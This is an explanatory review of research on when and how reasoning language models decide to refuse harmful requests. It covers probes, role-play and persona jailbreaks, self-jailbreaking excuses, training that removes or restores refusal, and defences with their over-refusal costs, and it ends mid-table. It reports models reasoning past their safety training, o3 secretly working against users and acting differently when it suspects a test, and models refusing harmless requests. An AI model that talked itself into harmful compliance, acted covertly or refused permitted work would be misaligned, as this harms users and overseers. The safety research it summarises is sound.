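Researchers have studied when a model decides whether to refuse by reading its internal activations or by restarting it partway through a reasoning trace. In several open models, the activations at the first token of reasoning largely predict whether the model will refuse, though far from perfectly. For some requests, the outcome depends on how the reasoning happens to begin. Role-play also seems to act early. The model still detects the harm in a request, but the signal is much weaker where the response starts.

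### Predicting refusal from the first token

A language model turns every token it reads or writes into a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one property from these numbers. The usual kind multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

P(refusal) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the activations, w is the weights, b is a constant, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Researchers find the weights using responses whose outcomes they know, then test the probe on other responses.

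In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora trained probes on four open reasoning models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. The models answered 2,500 harmful prompts, most of them disguised, and 6,750 harmless ones, many of which look harmful. Four safety classifiers voted on whether each final answer was a refusal. Each probe had to predict the result from only the activations at the first token of the reasoning trace.

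The researchers scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen refusal a higher score than a randomly chosen non-refusal. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The four models' probes scored between 0.84 and 0.95. Another probe, which received only the word itself, did little better than guessing, presumably because each model starts nearly all its traces the same way.

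Testing harmful and harmless prompts separately makes these scores more informative, because a probe that detected only harmfulness would also do well on a mixture of the two. The probe may still partly recognise types of prompt. GPT-OSS-20B refused 58% of the harmless prompts in one collection and 3% in another, so a probe could predict many of its refusals from the style of the question alone.

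The probes' yes-or-no predictions had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on refusals and on compliant answers) of between 76% and 88%. Probes placed at 20 points along the prompt predicted poorly until near the end, where their accuracy rose sharply.

Reasoning can affect an outcome even when the outcome is predictable in advance. A teacher may be able to predict which students will solve an exam question, but the students still have to work it out. Testing whether the reasoning matters requires changing it, cutting it short or leaving it out.

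### Holding the reasoning fixed

Ri and colleagues sampled eight traces for each prompt and cut each one after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. From each cut, they had the model write eight final answers. If q is the share of those answers that are refusals, their measure of disagreement is

continuation variance = 4q(1 − q)

| Refusal rate after a fixed prefix (q) | Continuation variance |
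|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.64 |
| 90% | 0.36 |
| 95% | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0.00 |

The measure is symmetric, so refusal rates of 5% and 95% both give 0.19. After a fifth of the trace, the average was already below 0.2 in all four models, and it fell further with longer prefixes. An average of 0.19 could arise because each prefix led to one outcome 95% of the time, or because about four fifths of the prefixes settled the outcome and the rest left both outcomes equally likely.

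Ri and colleagues conclude that thinking mostly follows a direction set at the start, and they describe it as largely post-hoc rationalization. But the model had to answer immediately after the cut, so low variance shows only that its answers at that point agreed with one another. The remaining four fifths of the trace might still have changed them. When the researchers compared different cuts, three of the models generally complied more as more of their reasoning was kept, while GPT-OSS-20B complied less.

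The variance is also low if each trace consistently leads to one outcome, even when different traces for the same prompt lead to opposite outcomes. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) looked for this pattern in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, using 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts and four models: GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-8B and two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. For each prompt, they sampled five traces and then five answers from each trace. A grader scored the answers from 0 (refusal) to 1 (specific and convincing help).

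If a prompt has two reasoning traces, one of which always leads to a score of 0 and the other always to 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 across all the answers but zero within each trace, because the score for that prompt depends entirely on the trace. Fixing the trace reduced the spread of scores in all four models. For GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation within a trace was 0.003.

The same prompt could lead to either outcome, so the decision was not always made before the reasoning began. But this comparison doesn't show which part of the trace mattered, because a finished trace often ends by stating whether the model will help. Yamaguchi and colleagues also point out that getting the same outcome in every trace wouldn't prove the decision came before the reasoning, since the model may still reach that outcome by reasoning.

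### Opening sentences

To find when the model decides whether to refuse, Yamaguchi and colleagues selected prompts whose outcome varied between reasoning traces but hardly at all between answers from the same trace. They cut the traces after each sentence and, unlike Ri and colleagues, had the model regenerate the rest of its reasoning before answering. They report this analysis for two models, with 32 prompts each. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, most of the variation in outcome disappeared within the first few sentences, and often after just one. In GPT-OSS-20B, the variation declined gradually over the whole trace.

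The researchers then took five opening sentences that R1-Distill-Llama-8B had written for the same request and had the model continue each one 15 times. The sentences meant much the same, but their average scores were 0.00, 0.07, 0.18, 0.87 and 0.98. In R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the same sentences led to scores of 0.13, 0.15, 0.58, 1.00 and 1.00. Both models were trained on the same teacher's traces, so they may have learned to associate the same openings with refusal.

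In these cases, the reasoning influences whether the model refuses, but hardly as an argument. None of the openings weighed reasons for or against helping. The model happened to choose one of several similar wordings, and the rest followed from that choice. This doesn't fit well with either the idea that a model talks itself into complying or the idea that it deliberates and discovers the harm.

Yamaguchi and colleagues' findings are closer to those of Ri and colleagues than the two papers' conclusions suggest. Both found that an early part of the trace usually settles whether the model refuses. They differ over whether the decision is still at all open when the reasoning starts, and much of that difference comes from the choice of prompts. Ri and colleagues averaged over all their prompts, while Yamaguchi and colleagues looked closely at those where the trace made the greatest difference.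 The probe was wrong in 12% to 24% of cases, which could include such prompts.

The contrast between the two models is harder to explain. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distillation teaches a model to imitate the form of deliberation without its function. OpenAI instead trained GPT-OSS-20B with reinforcement learning to reason about safety policies. But the models also differ in size and design, and comparing only one model of each kind can't show which difference is responsible.

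### Changes of stance in the text

Reasoning traces often appear to change direction, for example when a model raises a concern and then decides to help. Ri and colleagues tested how much these changes affect the final answer, using four traces for each of 250 harmful and 250 harmless prompts. Three frontier models labelled every sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. Where the stance changed, the researchers cut the trace before and after the change and sampled 100 final answers from each point.

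Between 15% and 34% of the traces contained at least one change of stance, depending on the model. Of these changes, 71% to 92% had no statistically significant effect on the refusal rate. About three quarters came when at least 95% of the sampled answers already agreed. The next table, calculated from the published averages, shows how the models differed.

| Model | Changes of stance per trace | Changes with a significant effect per trace | Share with an effect |
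|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.20 | 0.10 | 8% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 1.43 | 0.19 | 13% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.66 | 0.14 | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.32 | 0.09 | 28% |

GPT-OSS-20B changed its stance least often, but its changes were the most likely to have an effect. Qwen3-8B changed its stance nearly four times as often as GPT-OSS-20B, with almost no additional effect. Deliberation therefore does not necessarily have more influence in traces that look more deliberative.

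The minority of changes that had an effect nearly always (87% to 98% of the time) moved the outcome in the direction the text suggested. Such changes occurred about once every 5 to 11 traces. Real deliberation about safety seems rare in these models, but it does occur.

### Thinking compared with no thinking

Ri and colleagues also tested whether thinking changed the decision. They sampled 32 answers to each prompt with thinking and 32 without, and compared the majority outcomes. Depending on the model and the set of prompts, 70% to 97% of the decisions stayed the same.

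Where decisions did change, no model made fewer errors on both harmful and harmless prompts. Thinking made Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning more likely to comply with both kinds of prompt, and it made GPT-OSS-20B more likely to refuse both. This looks like a shift in each model's threshold for refusing. A more lenient comparison, which counted any change in the refusal rate, led to much the same conclusion, though Phi-4-Reasoning was a mild exception. Forcing the models to think longer than they normally would changed little.

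The result is evidence against the idea that thinking generally makes these models better judges of harm. Thinking still has some influence, since it reverses up to 30% of decisions. Part of that effect may come from the comparison itself, because answering immediately is unusual for a model trained to think every time.

All four models are open and have at most 20 billion parameters. In Anthropic's tests on its harder prompts, thinking lowered both error rates in Claude Opus 4.5, so thinking can help. The type of request may matter as much as the model. Ri and colleagues cite other studies in which early activations predicted the answers to easy reasoning questions much better than answers to hard ones. Harmful goals that a model must piece together from several passages may be like those hard questions. The decision to refuse is unlikely to be fixed at the first token when it depends on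 an inference the model hasn't yet made. In Fu and colleagues' tests on such goals, GPT-OSS-20B responded safely far more often at high reasoning effort than at low.

### A refusal signal that drops at the end

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, instead place the critical moment at the end of the reasoning trace. They trained a probe to tell refusals from ordinary answers, then used it to score every position in the reasoning that models wrote about harmful requests. In poorly aligned models, the refusal score rose, levelled off at about the height seen in safer models of the same family, and then fell sharply over the last few tokens before the answer, a drop the researchers call the refusal cliff. Models that performed well on safety tests showed little or no cliff, and in some of them the score rose at the end.

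They interpret the high score as an intention to refuse that the model later suppresses. But their examples of refusal all came from responses to harmful requests, and their examples of ordinary answers came from everyday conversations, so the probe may have learned to detect a harmful subject as much as an intention to refuse. On this weaker reading, the model recognises the harm throughout its reasoning but never commits to refusing.

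Reasoning contributes to the drop in either case. When Yin and colleagues cut the thinking short and forced the models to answer, the drop was smaller and the models refused more often. This agrees with Ri and colleagues' finding that three of their models became more compliant as more of each reasoning trace was kept.

In a causal test, the researchers traced the cliff to a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Most heads had little influence on the refusal score at the end of the reasoning, but a few lowered it strongly. When the researchers disabled those few, the share of harmful answers in poorly aligned models fell below 10%. The test included no harmless prompts, so the edited models may just have become more likely to refuse any request. The researchers also warn that disabling many heads can make a model's output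 collapse, which would count as an improvement if only harmful answers were measured.

All three studies tested R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Taken at face value, their results place its decision at the start of its reasoning, in the opening sentence and in the final tokens. Ri and colleagues measured the distance between the model's activations for eventual refusals and for eventual compliant answers at each point in the reasoning trace. The gap was wide at the first token, narrow in the middle and wide again at the end. They found the same pattern in eight other models of up to 32 billion parameters.

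These results can all be true of one model. If it recognises the harm in most harmful requests, a probe for recognised harm will give high scores in the middle of the trace, whether the model eventually refuses or complies. Traces with either outcome would look alike at that stage, apart from differences in what they discuss. They would separate again at the end, when the signal persists in some and drops sharply in others, and an initial leaning could make one outcome more likely. The three studies don't test this explanation, because none applied both kinds of measurement to the same traces.

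### Roles as directions in the activations

Researchers have used similar methods to study what happens when a model adopts a role. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) gave three open models 275 roles, from reviewer to ghost, and averaged each model's activations over its answers in each role and over its answers as itself. Subtracting one average from another gives a direction. Researchers can measure how far a response's activations lie along that direction, or shift them either way along it.

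In all three models, roles differed most along much the same direction. Professional roles such as evaluator and consultant lay near one end, with the model's normal assistant character, while fantastical figures such as bards and ghosts lay at the other. Lu and colleagues call the direction from the average role to the normal assistant the Assistant Axis. A version of Gemma without assistant training had nearly the same pattern of roles, so models probably learn most of it from ordinary text.

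This pattern may explain why Hu and colleagues found almost no change in refusal, on average, across their mostly professional personas. A role such as consultant is close to a model's usual character, and the models in Lu and colleagues' study typically kept describing themselves as AI assistants when given such roles.

To test whether the axis affects safety, the researchers used 1,100 pairs of a harmful question and a persona designed to get an answer to it. Harmful answers made up 65% to 89% of responses with the persona and 0.5% to 4.5% without it. Pushing the activations towards the assistant end of the axis reduced harmful answers substantially, but refusals rose only slightly and only in some models. Counting refusals alone would have missed most of this improvement, because the model more often stayed in the conversation and gave a harmless answer. For example, Llama 3.3 70B, playing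 an extremist who favoured sabotage, suggested organising a boycott.

A gentler intervention only stopped the activations from falling below their typical level on the axis. It cut harmful answers by nearly 60% in two models without an overall drop in scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and emotional intelligence, though none of those tests measures over-refusal.

Distance from the assistant is only part of the explanation. In another experiment, the model answered an unrelated question in a role and then received a harmful one. Its second answer was harmful more often when its first lay further from the assistant end, but the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers as a demon. This matches the behavioural evidence that the content of a role matters more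 than having one.

A model can also return to its usual character during a conversation. Qwen 3 32B, playing a broker of illegal financial information, consistently gave unethical advice at first. After the user asked for several practical explanations, its activations moved back to their normal range, and it refused the next harmful question in half of the reruns.

### A persona that suppresses refusal

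Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, studied a more specific direction, found by comparing prompts that describe a compliant character with prompts that describe the opposite. They added this persona direction to the activations of two small chat models, then tried to cancel its effect by removing it. The table shows the outcomes on 313 harmful prompts.

| Intervention | Llama-3.1-8B refused | Llama-3.1-8B complied | Llama-3.1-8B gave incoherent or partial output | Qwen2.5-7B refused |
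|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% | 69.0% |
| Persona signal added | 1.6% | 42.2% | 56.2% | 31.9% |
| Added, then removed at the same point | 96.8% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 67.1% |
| Added, then removed slightly later | 85.9% | 10.2% | 3.8% | 75.7% |
| Added, then a random signal removed | 1.6% | 44.4% | 54.0% | 32.3% |

The persona signal and the refusal signal were only partly opposed. The cosine between their directions was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite. Strengthening the refusal signal before the persona signal came in did not restore refusal, but strengthening it afterwards restored refusal partly in Llama and fully in Qwen. Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes a decision to refuse, but the persona prevents that decision from affecting its behaviour.

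The recovery to 96.8% is weak evidence for that conclusion, because removing a signal at the point where it was added mostly undoes the edit. The recovery to 85.9%, from removing the signal at a later point, is more informative. However, more than half of Llama's outputs were incoherent or partial after the persona signal was added, which suggests that the edit pushed the model well outside its normal operation. An ordinary persona prompt may not act the same way.

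The graders also disagreed on some results. When the researchers strengthened the refusal signal early, one grader marked 98% of Llama's answers as unsafe, while another gave them an average harm score below 1%. This makes it hard to interpret why the intervention failed.

The compliant persona was almost unrelated to the Assistant Axis, with cosines of 0.10 and 0.13. A model could therefore become more compliant while staying close to its usual assistant character, which may be another reason why distance along the axis predicts harmful answers only moderately well.

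### Role-play and the harm signal

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, used real role-play prompts instead of an artificial persona signal. They tested four open models on harmful requests, with and without four role-play framings. For each request, they also wrote a harmless counterpart on the same topic and in the same form. The models refused between 41% and 99% of the harmful requests without role-play, depending on the model and the collection of requests, but average refusal rates fell to 10% or less when role-play was added.

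The researchers measured how differently each model represented harmful and harmless requests, first at the words of the request and then at the last tokens before the response. If r is the average difference without role-play and δ the average difference with it, the share of the original signal that remains is

retention = (δ · r) / (r · r)

A retention of 1 means that role-play left the signal at full strength, and 0 means that none of it remained in the original direction. Three models had enough surviving refusals to compare with the overturned ones. In these models, when role-play overturned a refusal, retention was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the start of the response. When the refusal survived, retention at the start of the response was 0.26 to 0.30.

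Part of the difference between the two positions arises because these models process text from left to right. Activations at the request can't reflect instructions that come after it, but activations at the start of the response can. Comparing overturned and surviving refusals avoids this problem because it uses the same position for both. The comparison suggests that the models refused more often when more of the harm signal reached the start of the response.

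Interventions supported a causal link between this difference and refusal. Adding the missing difference back just before the response restored refusal, in the best cases for every request tested. Removing the corresponding signal from plain harmful requests made the models stop refusing most of them. Chowdhury and colleagues chose and tested these edits on the same requests, which tends to exaggerate how well the edits work. In later tests on new requests, replacing the output of a few attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B with their output from a prompt without the fictional scenario lowered harmful compliance by 56 percentage points.

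Reversing the average effect of the fictional scenario also raised refusals of harmless requests, by 34 percentage points in Llama and 87 in Gemma. Replacing individual attention heads hardly changed these refusals, but only 14% of Llama's answers to the harmless role-play prompts had been useful before the change, so the test could reveal little damage. The interventions show that activations at the start of the response control refusal, but not that restoring the signal helps a model tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

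The researchers also varied the parts of the prompt so they could separate the effect of the persona from that of the fiction around it. Adding a persona to a prompt that already had a scenario and response instructions raised harmful compliance by 12 points on average. Adding the scenario to the instructions raised it by 38 points, and adding the instructions to the scenario raised it by 54 points. Much of the apparent effect of personas in other studies may therefore come from the accompanying framing.

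Llama-3.1-70B showed the same weakening of the signal, although role-play raised its harmful compliance only to 34%. Turning thinking on in Qwen3-14B made little difference to its compliance under role-play. It complied with 91% of the harmful requests in AdvBench with thinking on and 97% with it off, and with 88% of those in another collection in both modes. The researchers measured the signal before the first word of reasoning, so role-play had already weakened it by the time the model could think about the request. The limit of 1,536 tokens for the trace and the answer together may have left reasoning little room to make up for this.

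## Training experiments: how reasoning models lose refusal and how it is restored

Training a model to reason can remove most of its refusals, even when the training data covers only mathematics, science or code. In one experiment, 50 safety examples were enough to restore refusal of openly harmful requests. It is harder to train models to refuse disguised harmful requests, and training that succeeds often makes them refuse many more harmless requests too.

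### Refusals lost through harmless training

In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach tested nine open reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and the non-reasoning models they were built from. On StrongREJECT, a set of 313 openly harmful requests, attack success rates were below 5% for the original models and between 60% and 95% for the reasoning models. Some of the nine had learned from worked solutions and others through reinforcement learning, so the loss of refusal isn't specific to one training method. It also doesn't take much training, since the s1.1 models learned to reason from only 1,000 examples in science, mathematics and puzzles.

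A judge rated each answer from 1 to 5, and any score above 1 counted as a successful attack, even if the answer was mostly unhelpful with one useful detail. The rates therefore overstate how often the reasoning models gave substantial help, but the original models' rates stayed below 5% under the same scoring.

Models that read images can also lose refusals. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps*, report that the attack success rate on a benchmark of image-based attacks was 19.1% for Qwen2.5-VL and 69.1% for R1-Onevision, a reasoning model built from it.

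Yong and Bach use the term self-jailbreaking for cases in which a model reasons its way past its own refusal training, although the user has not tried to deceive it. For example, when a user asked for a plan to steal customers' card details from a shop, one model supposed that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, and helped. Depending on the model, between 20% and 60% of successful attacks involved such an excuse. The researchers found none of the excuses' most common phrases, such as "maybe the user" or "hypothetical", in s1.1's training data, so that model probably didn't copy its excuses from the data.

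The models could still recognize harmful requests. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the model correctly described the request as harmful or illegal in its reasoning trace. When asked to classify the StrongREJECT requests, the models labelled 95% to 99% of them as unsafe. The classification result is weaker evidence, because every request in the set is harmful and a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%.

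### What the excuses do

To find out why s1.1-7B complied, Yong and Bach identified two directions in the activations of the model it was built from. One separates complying from refusing, and the other separates judging a request unsafe from judging it safe. At the last token of the StrongREJECT prompts, s1.1-7B's activations were already on the complying side, while the original model's were far on the refusing side. Part of the change therefore occurs before any reasoning. This fits the evidence that a probe can largely predict refusal from the first token of a reasoning trace.

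The excuses then push the model further toward compliance. The researchers took 102 self-jailbreaking cases and regenerated the sentence containing the excuse until it contained no excuse. The original sentences raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered the perceived-harm score by 2.9. The replacements changed these scores by only −0.2 and 0.1, respectively. Strengthening the perceived-harm signal just after an excuse made the model refuse more often.

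This is close to a direct test of whether justifications cause compliance. But the sentence comparison measured changes in activations, not in final answers, so it doesn't show how many harmful answers the justifications caused.

Making a reasoning model answer without reasoning gives a rough estimate of how much the reasoning contributes to unsafe responses. *STAR-S* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did this with two 14-billion-parameter models. In R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, safe responses to the undisguised requests in AdvBench rose from 59% to 100%. Across six sets of disguised requests, safe responses rose from 22% to 59% in that model but only from 21% to 25% in Qwen3-14B. Reasoning therefore accounts for many of the distilled model's unsafe responses but very few of Qwen3-14B's, at least on disguised requests.

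### Repair with 50 examples

Yong and Bach then retrained s1.1-7B from the original model, adding 50 safety examples to the 1,000 reasoning examples. The 50 came from STAR-1, a set of 1,000 traces in which a model reasons about written safety policies before answering. They did the same with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives attack success rates.

| Requests | s1.1-7B | s1.1-7B with safety examples | Llama reasoning model | Llama with safety examples |
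|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, undisguised | 80.2% | 4.9% | 81.7% | 8.1% |
| WildJailbreak, disguised | 90.7% | 19.7% | 94.1% | 24.6% |

The retrained s1.1-7B did as well as before on mathematics and science questions. Using all 1,000 STAR-1 examples barely improved the Llama results, to 7.8% and 21.4%. STAR-1 consists of plainly worded requests, so better protection against disguised requests probably requires training on disguised examples, not just more data.

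The model still made excuses after retraining, and about 37% of its safe responses followed a trace that contained one. But it had become less compliant overall, and the excuses no longer led it to help. Because excuses affect models differently, an excuse in a trace is a poor guide to whether the model will comply. These safety tests contain only harmful requests, so they don't show whether the retrained models also refused harmless requests more often.

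### Rewarding harmful answers

Developers can also reinforce harmful behaviour directly, usually by mistake. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger deliberately did this to test whether earlier training in good character would protect a model. They first taught gpt-oss-20b a constitution of five rules, including honesty and avoiding harm, using synthetic documents about the rules, example answers, and reinforcement learning with a judge that checked answers against the constitution.

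They then rewarded the model for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems, and penalised it for answering the same requests in plain form. Without character training, gpt-oss-20b's rate of seriously harmful answers to new rewritten requests rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. The character-trained models were at 60% by then and had caught up by step 120. Rewarding them for following the constitution on some of the other prompts slowed the rise, but the rate still reached 65%. The delay was about as long in a version that had never learned the rule about harm, so that rule didn't cause it.

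The models differed more in what they wrote before answering. The character-trained models argued that a rule didn't apply before 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for gpt-oss-20b. One character-trained model reasoned that a crime caused no serious harm because it was non-lethal, whereas gpt-oss-20b often treated the request as an ordinary optimisation problem.

Both kinds of model gave harmful answers at about the same rate, even though one made excuses nearly three times as often, so the models didn't need excuses to comply in this experiment. Plausibly, the reward taught both kinds to comply, and the models that had learned explicit rules also learned to argue around them. Reminding the character-trained models of their constitution, in the prompt or at the start of the reasoning, didn't bring the rate of harmful answers close to its original level.

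The setup was artificial because half of each training batch consisted of rewritten requests, and the experiment used only one 20-billion-parameter model. It shows that character training can fail under direct pressure, but it doesn't measure how often such pressure arises in practice.

### Deliberative alignment

The best-known attempt to make reasoning support refusal is deliberative alignment, which Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in December 2024. It teaches a model the text of its safety policies and how to reason about them. Suppose a policy allows advice on unlocking one's own phone but not someone else's. The training works as follows:

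1. OpenAI starts with a reasoning model that has had no safety training. It gives the model a request about a locked phone together with the policy, and the model writes its reasoning and an answer.
2. A judge model, which can also see the policy, scores the results. OpenAI keeps only the good ones.
3. OpenAI removes the policy from the prompt and trains the model to reproduce the reasoning and the answer. To do this, the model has to recall the policy itself.
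4. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, a judge with access to the policy scores new answers. It doesn't see the reasoning, so the model has no incentive to write reasoning that merely looks good to the judge.

OpenAI reported that o1, trained in this way, resisted disguised harmful requests better than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless ones. This suggests o1 is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but the two models differ in much more than their safety training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the method's effect.

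Later test results have been more mixed. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* tested four open models, including GPT-OSS-20B, whose training also included reasoning about policies. GPT-OSS-20B complied with the fewest harmful prompts (26.5%) but also refused the most harmless ones (44.9%). It was much more cautious than the other three models, but it was also better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart, with a d′ of 0.76 compared with 0.26 to 0.43.

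Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI applied the method to a different problem in 2025, training o3 not to deceive or secretly work against its users. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of test cases. However, the models often wrote that they might be in a test, and this belief made covert actions less likely, so some of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use. The effect seemed durable, since it weakened only slightly after further training in other skills.

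### Nine methods on the same prompts

Many researchers have developed cheaper ways to get open models to reason about safety. Ri and colleagues compared nine of them. Three insert text while the model is reasoning, without changing its weights:

- SafePath starts the trace with a short sentence about considering safety first.
- PSR stops every 32 tokens to ask the model whether its text is harmful, and discards the latest passage if the answer is yes.
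- SafeRemind inserts a question about possible harm when the model suddenly becomes more certain of its next words.

The other six retrain the model. STAR-1 uses the policy-based traces described above. SafeKey adds training on the sentence at which a trace turns towards safety. R1-ACT uses traces that identify a harmful request and then stop. ThinkSafe has each model generate its own safety examples, then filters them. STAIR and RAPO teach safety reasoning from examples and then reinforce the better attempts. RAPO is also designed to match the amount of safety reasoning to the risk of the request.

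Ri and colleagues drew the prompts from the same difficult collections they used in their probe experiments. The table gives both error rates for Qwen3-8B and d′ values calculated from the published rates for three of the four models.

| Method | Harmful prompts answered, Qwen3-8B | Harmless prompts refused, Qwen3-8B | d′, Qwen3-8B | d′, Phi-4-Reasoning | d′, GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
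| None | 86.9% | 6.0% | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| PSR | 86.9% | 6.1% | 0.42 | −0.09 | 0.71 |
| SafeRemind | 80.8% | 11.0% | 0.36 | −0.10 | 0.82 |
| SafePath | 68.2% | 13.5% | 0.63 | −0.11 | 0.79 |
| STAR-1 | 41.0% | 45.5% | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| SafeKey | 56.3% | 28.0% | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| R1-ACT | 57.0% | 37.8% | 0.13 | 0.19 | −0.03 |
| ThinkSafe | 30.9% | 44.6% | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| RAPO | 34.7% | 35.0% | 0.78 | −0.22 | −0.30 |
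| STAIR | 53.8% | 45.3% | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

STAR-1 more than halved attack success in Qwen3-8B, but almost entirely by making the model more cautious. Given 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, the trained model would answer 459 fewer of the harmful ones and refuse 395 more of the harmless ones. The threshold c fell from 1.34 to −0.06, and d′ fell from 0.43 to 0.34.

A negative d′ means that a model refused harmless prompts more often than harmful ones. All three inserted reminders had this effect on Phi-4-Reasoning. With SafePath, it refused 68% of the harmful prompts and 72% of the harmless ones.

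Ri and colleagues conclude that the defences generally reduce one type of error but increase the other. Indeed, none of them lowered both error rates in any of the four models, but the d′ values are a little more encouraging. ThinkSafe raised d′ in all three models in the table, although the small rise in GPT-OSS-20B could be due to chance. In the fourth model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, the reminders raised d′ from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.58, and RAPO raised it to 0.93. These models got somewhat better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, but their thresholds moved so far that they also refused many more harmless prompts.

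No method worked equally well on all four models. STAR-1 undid some of OpenAI's safety training in GPT-OSS-20B, raising harmful compliance from 26.5% to 71.7%. Ri and colleagues largely kept each method's original training settings for every model, and settings chosen for one model may suit another badly. The failures therefore show that the published recipes don't transfer reliably between models, though some methods might still work with careful tuning.

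The defences also didn't make the visible reasoning influence the answer more. In Olmo-3-7B-Think, all three reminders cut both the total number of changes of stance and the number that affected the answer by more than 60%. Training on a model's own traces, as in ThinkSafe and STAIR, also reduced both. Training on traces from other models, as in STAR-1 and SafeKey, reduced the total but preserved most of the changes that affected the answer. The methods mostly changed whether the models refused, without making them consider requests more carefully.

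### Results from the methods' developers

People who develop such methods usually report better results. SafeThink, from Ghosal and colleagues, uses a safety classifier to check each reasoning step. It discards any step that looks unsafe, inserts the reminder "Wait, think safely" and lets the model continue. In tests on image-and-text models, average attack success fell from 44.0% to 5.3%, while accuracy on reasoning problems stayed at about 63.5%. SafePath lowered attack success only to 31.8% in the same comparison.

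Intervening in the first one to three reasoning steps was usually enough, which again suggests that the start of a trace matters most. The wording also mattered, since a reminder to think again that didn't mention safety left the reasoning below the safety threshold. This resembles the self-critique results, where the content of the instruction mattered more than the extra round of thinking.

The test favours SafeThink in two ways. The researchers chose the reminder using samples from the same four benchmarks on which they evaluated it. They also checked for side effects with mathematics problems that include images, which a safety classifier is unlikely to flag. How often SafeThink refuses harmless requests that look harmful would depend mainly on how often the classifier mistakes them for harmful ones.

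STAR-S, which is unrelated to STAR-1, trains a model on its own answers over several rounds. The model receives a request, a set of safety rules and often the beginning of a flawed reasoning trace that leads towards a harmful answer. It has to correct the reasoning, and if it fails, it gets a hint that the request is harmful. Wu, Zhao and colleagues keep the refusals of harmful requests and the helpful answers to harmless ones. They train the original model on these examples without the rules in the prompt, then use the trained model to generate examples for the next round.

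After two rounds, the share of safe responses to six sets of disguised requests rose from 22% to 94% in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and from 21% to 96% in Qwen3-14B. Removing the flawed beginnings weakened the defence. Over-refusal was 11.6% and 14.1%, respectively. Leaving out the rules about being helpful raised it to 15.9% and 18.7% with almost no gain in safety, so some over-refusal comes from how developers write the rules and isn't needed to resist attacks.

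The contrast with Ri and colleagues' results comes largely from the choice of test prompts. Wu, Zhao and colleagues measured over-refusal on XSTest and OKTest, which consist mostly of short questions. In Ri and colleagues' tests, GPT-OSS-20B refused 7.9% of the harmless questions in XSTest but 58.1% of the harder ones in OR-Bench. An untreated Qwen3-8B complied with 11.9% of the requests in AdvBench but 91.2% of those in FORTRESS, a set of expert-written attacks. Its d′ is about 3.5 when calculated from AdvBench and XSTest, but 0.43 on the difficult prompts. Because d′ depends on the prompts used, values from different papers can't be compared directly.

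STAR-1's measured effectiveness also depends on the test prompts. In Wu, Zhao and colleagues' comparison, Qwen3-14B trained on STAR-1 gave no unsafe answers to AdvBench, but it answered unsafely to 23% of WildJailbreak requests and 87% of requests disguised as encrypted text in a programming task.

Some developers' results leave open how much the reasoning itself contributes. Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-to-Defend*, trained models to end each reasoning step with a marker that labels it safe, unsafe or in need of rethinking. They compared this with training on ordinary safety examples. Against requests rewritten by an attacking model, both approaches cut attack success in Qwen2-7B from 62% to zero, so the reasoning added no measurable benefit there. It did help Mistral-7B, where attack success fell from 40% to 11% with the marked reasoning but rose to 46% with the ordinary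 examples.

Training can also improve how a model reasons about principles without changing how often it refuses. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained five models to draft an answer, criticise it against whatever principles the prompt contains, and revise it. A model judge preferred these answers to those from ordinary system prompts in 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons on new principles. On adversarial prompts, the refusal rate didn't change significantly, but when the models refused, they more often cited a principle, explained the refusal and offered alternatives.

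### Which parts of a refusal example matter

Over-refusal also depends on how the example refusals are written. In the training experiment with four small base models discussed earlier, Kim and Kim varied the position of the stock refusal sentence, removed either that sentence or the explanation, and made the explanation more or less specific. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on harmless prompts from XSTest and harmful ones from AdvBench, with d′ calculated from the rounded rates.

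| Training responses to harmful requests | Llama: harmless answered / harmful answered | Llama d′ | Mistral: harmless answered / harmful answered | Mistral d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
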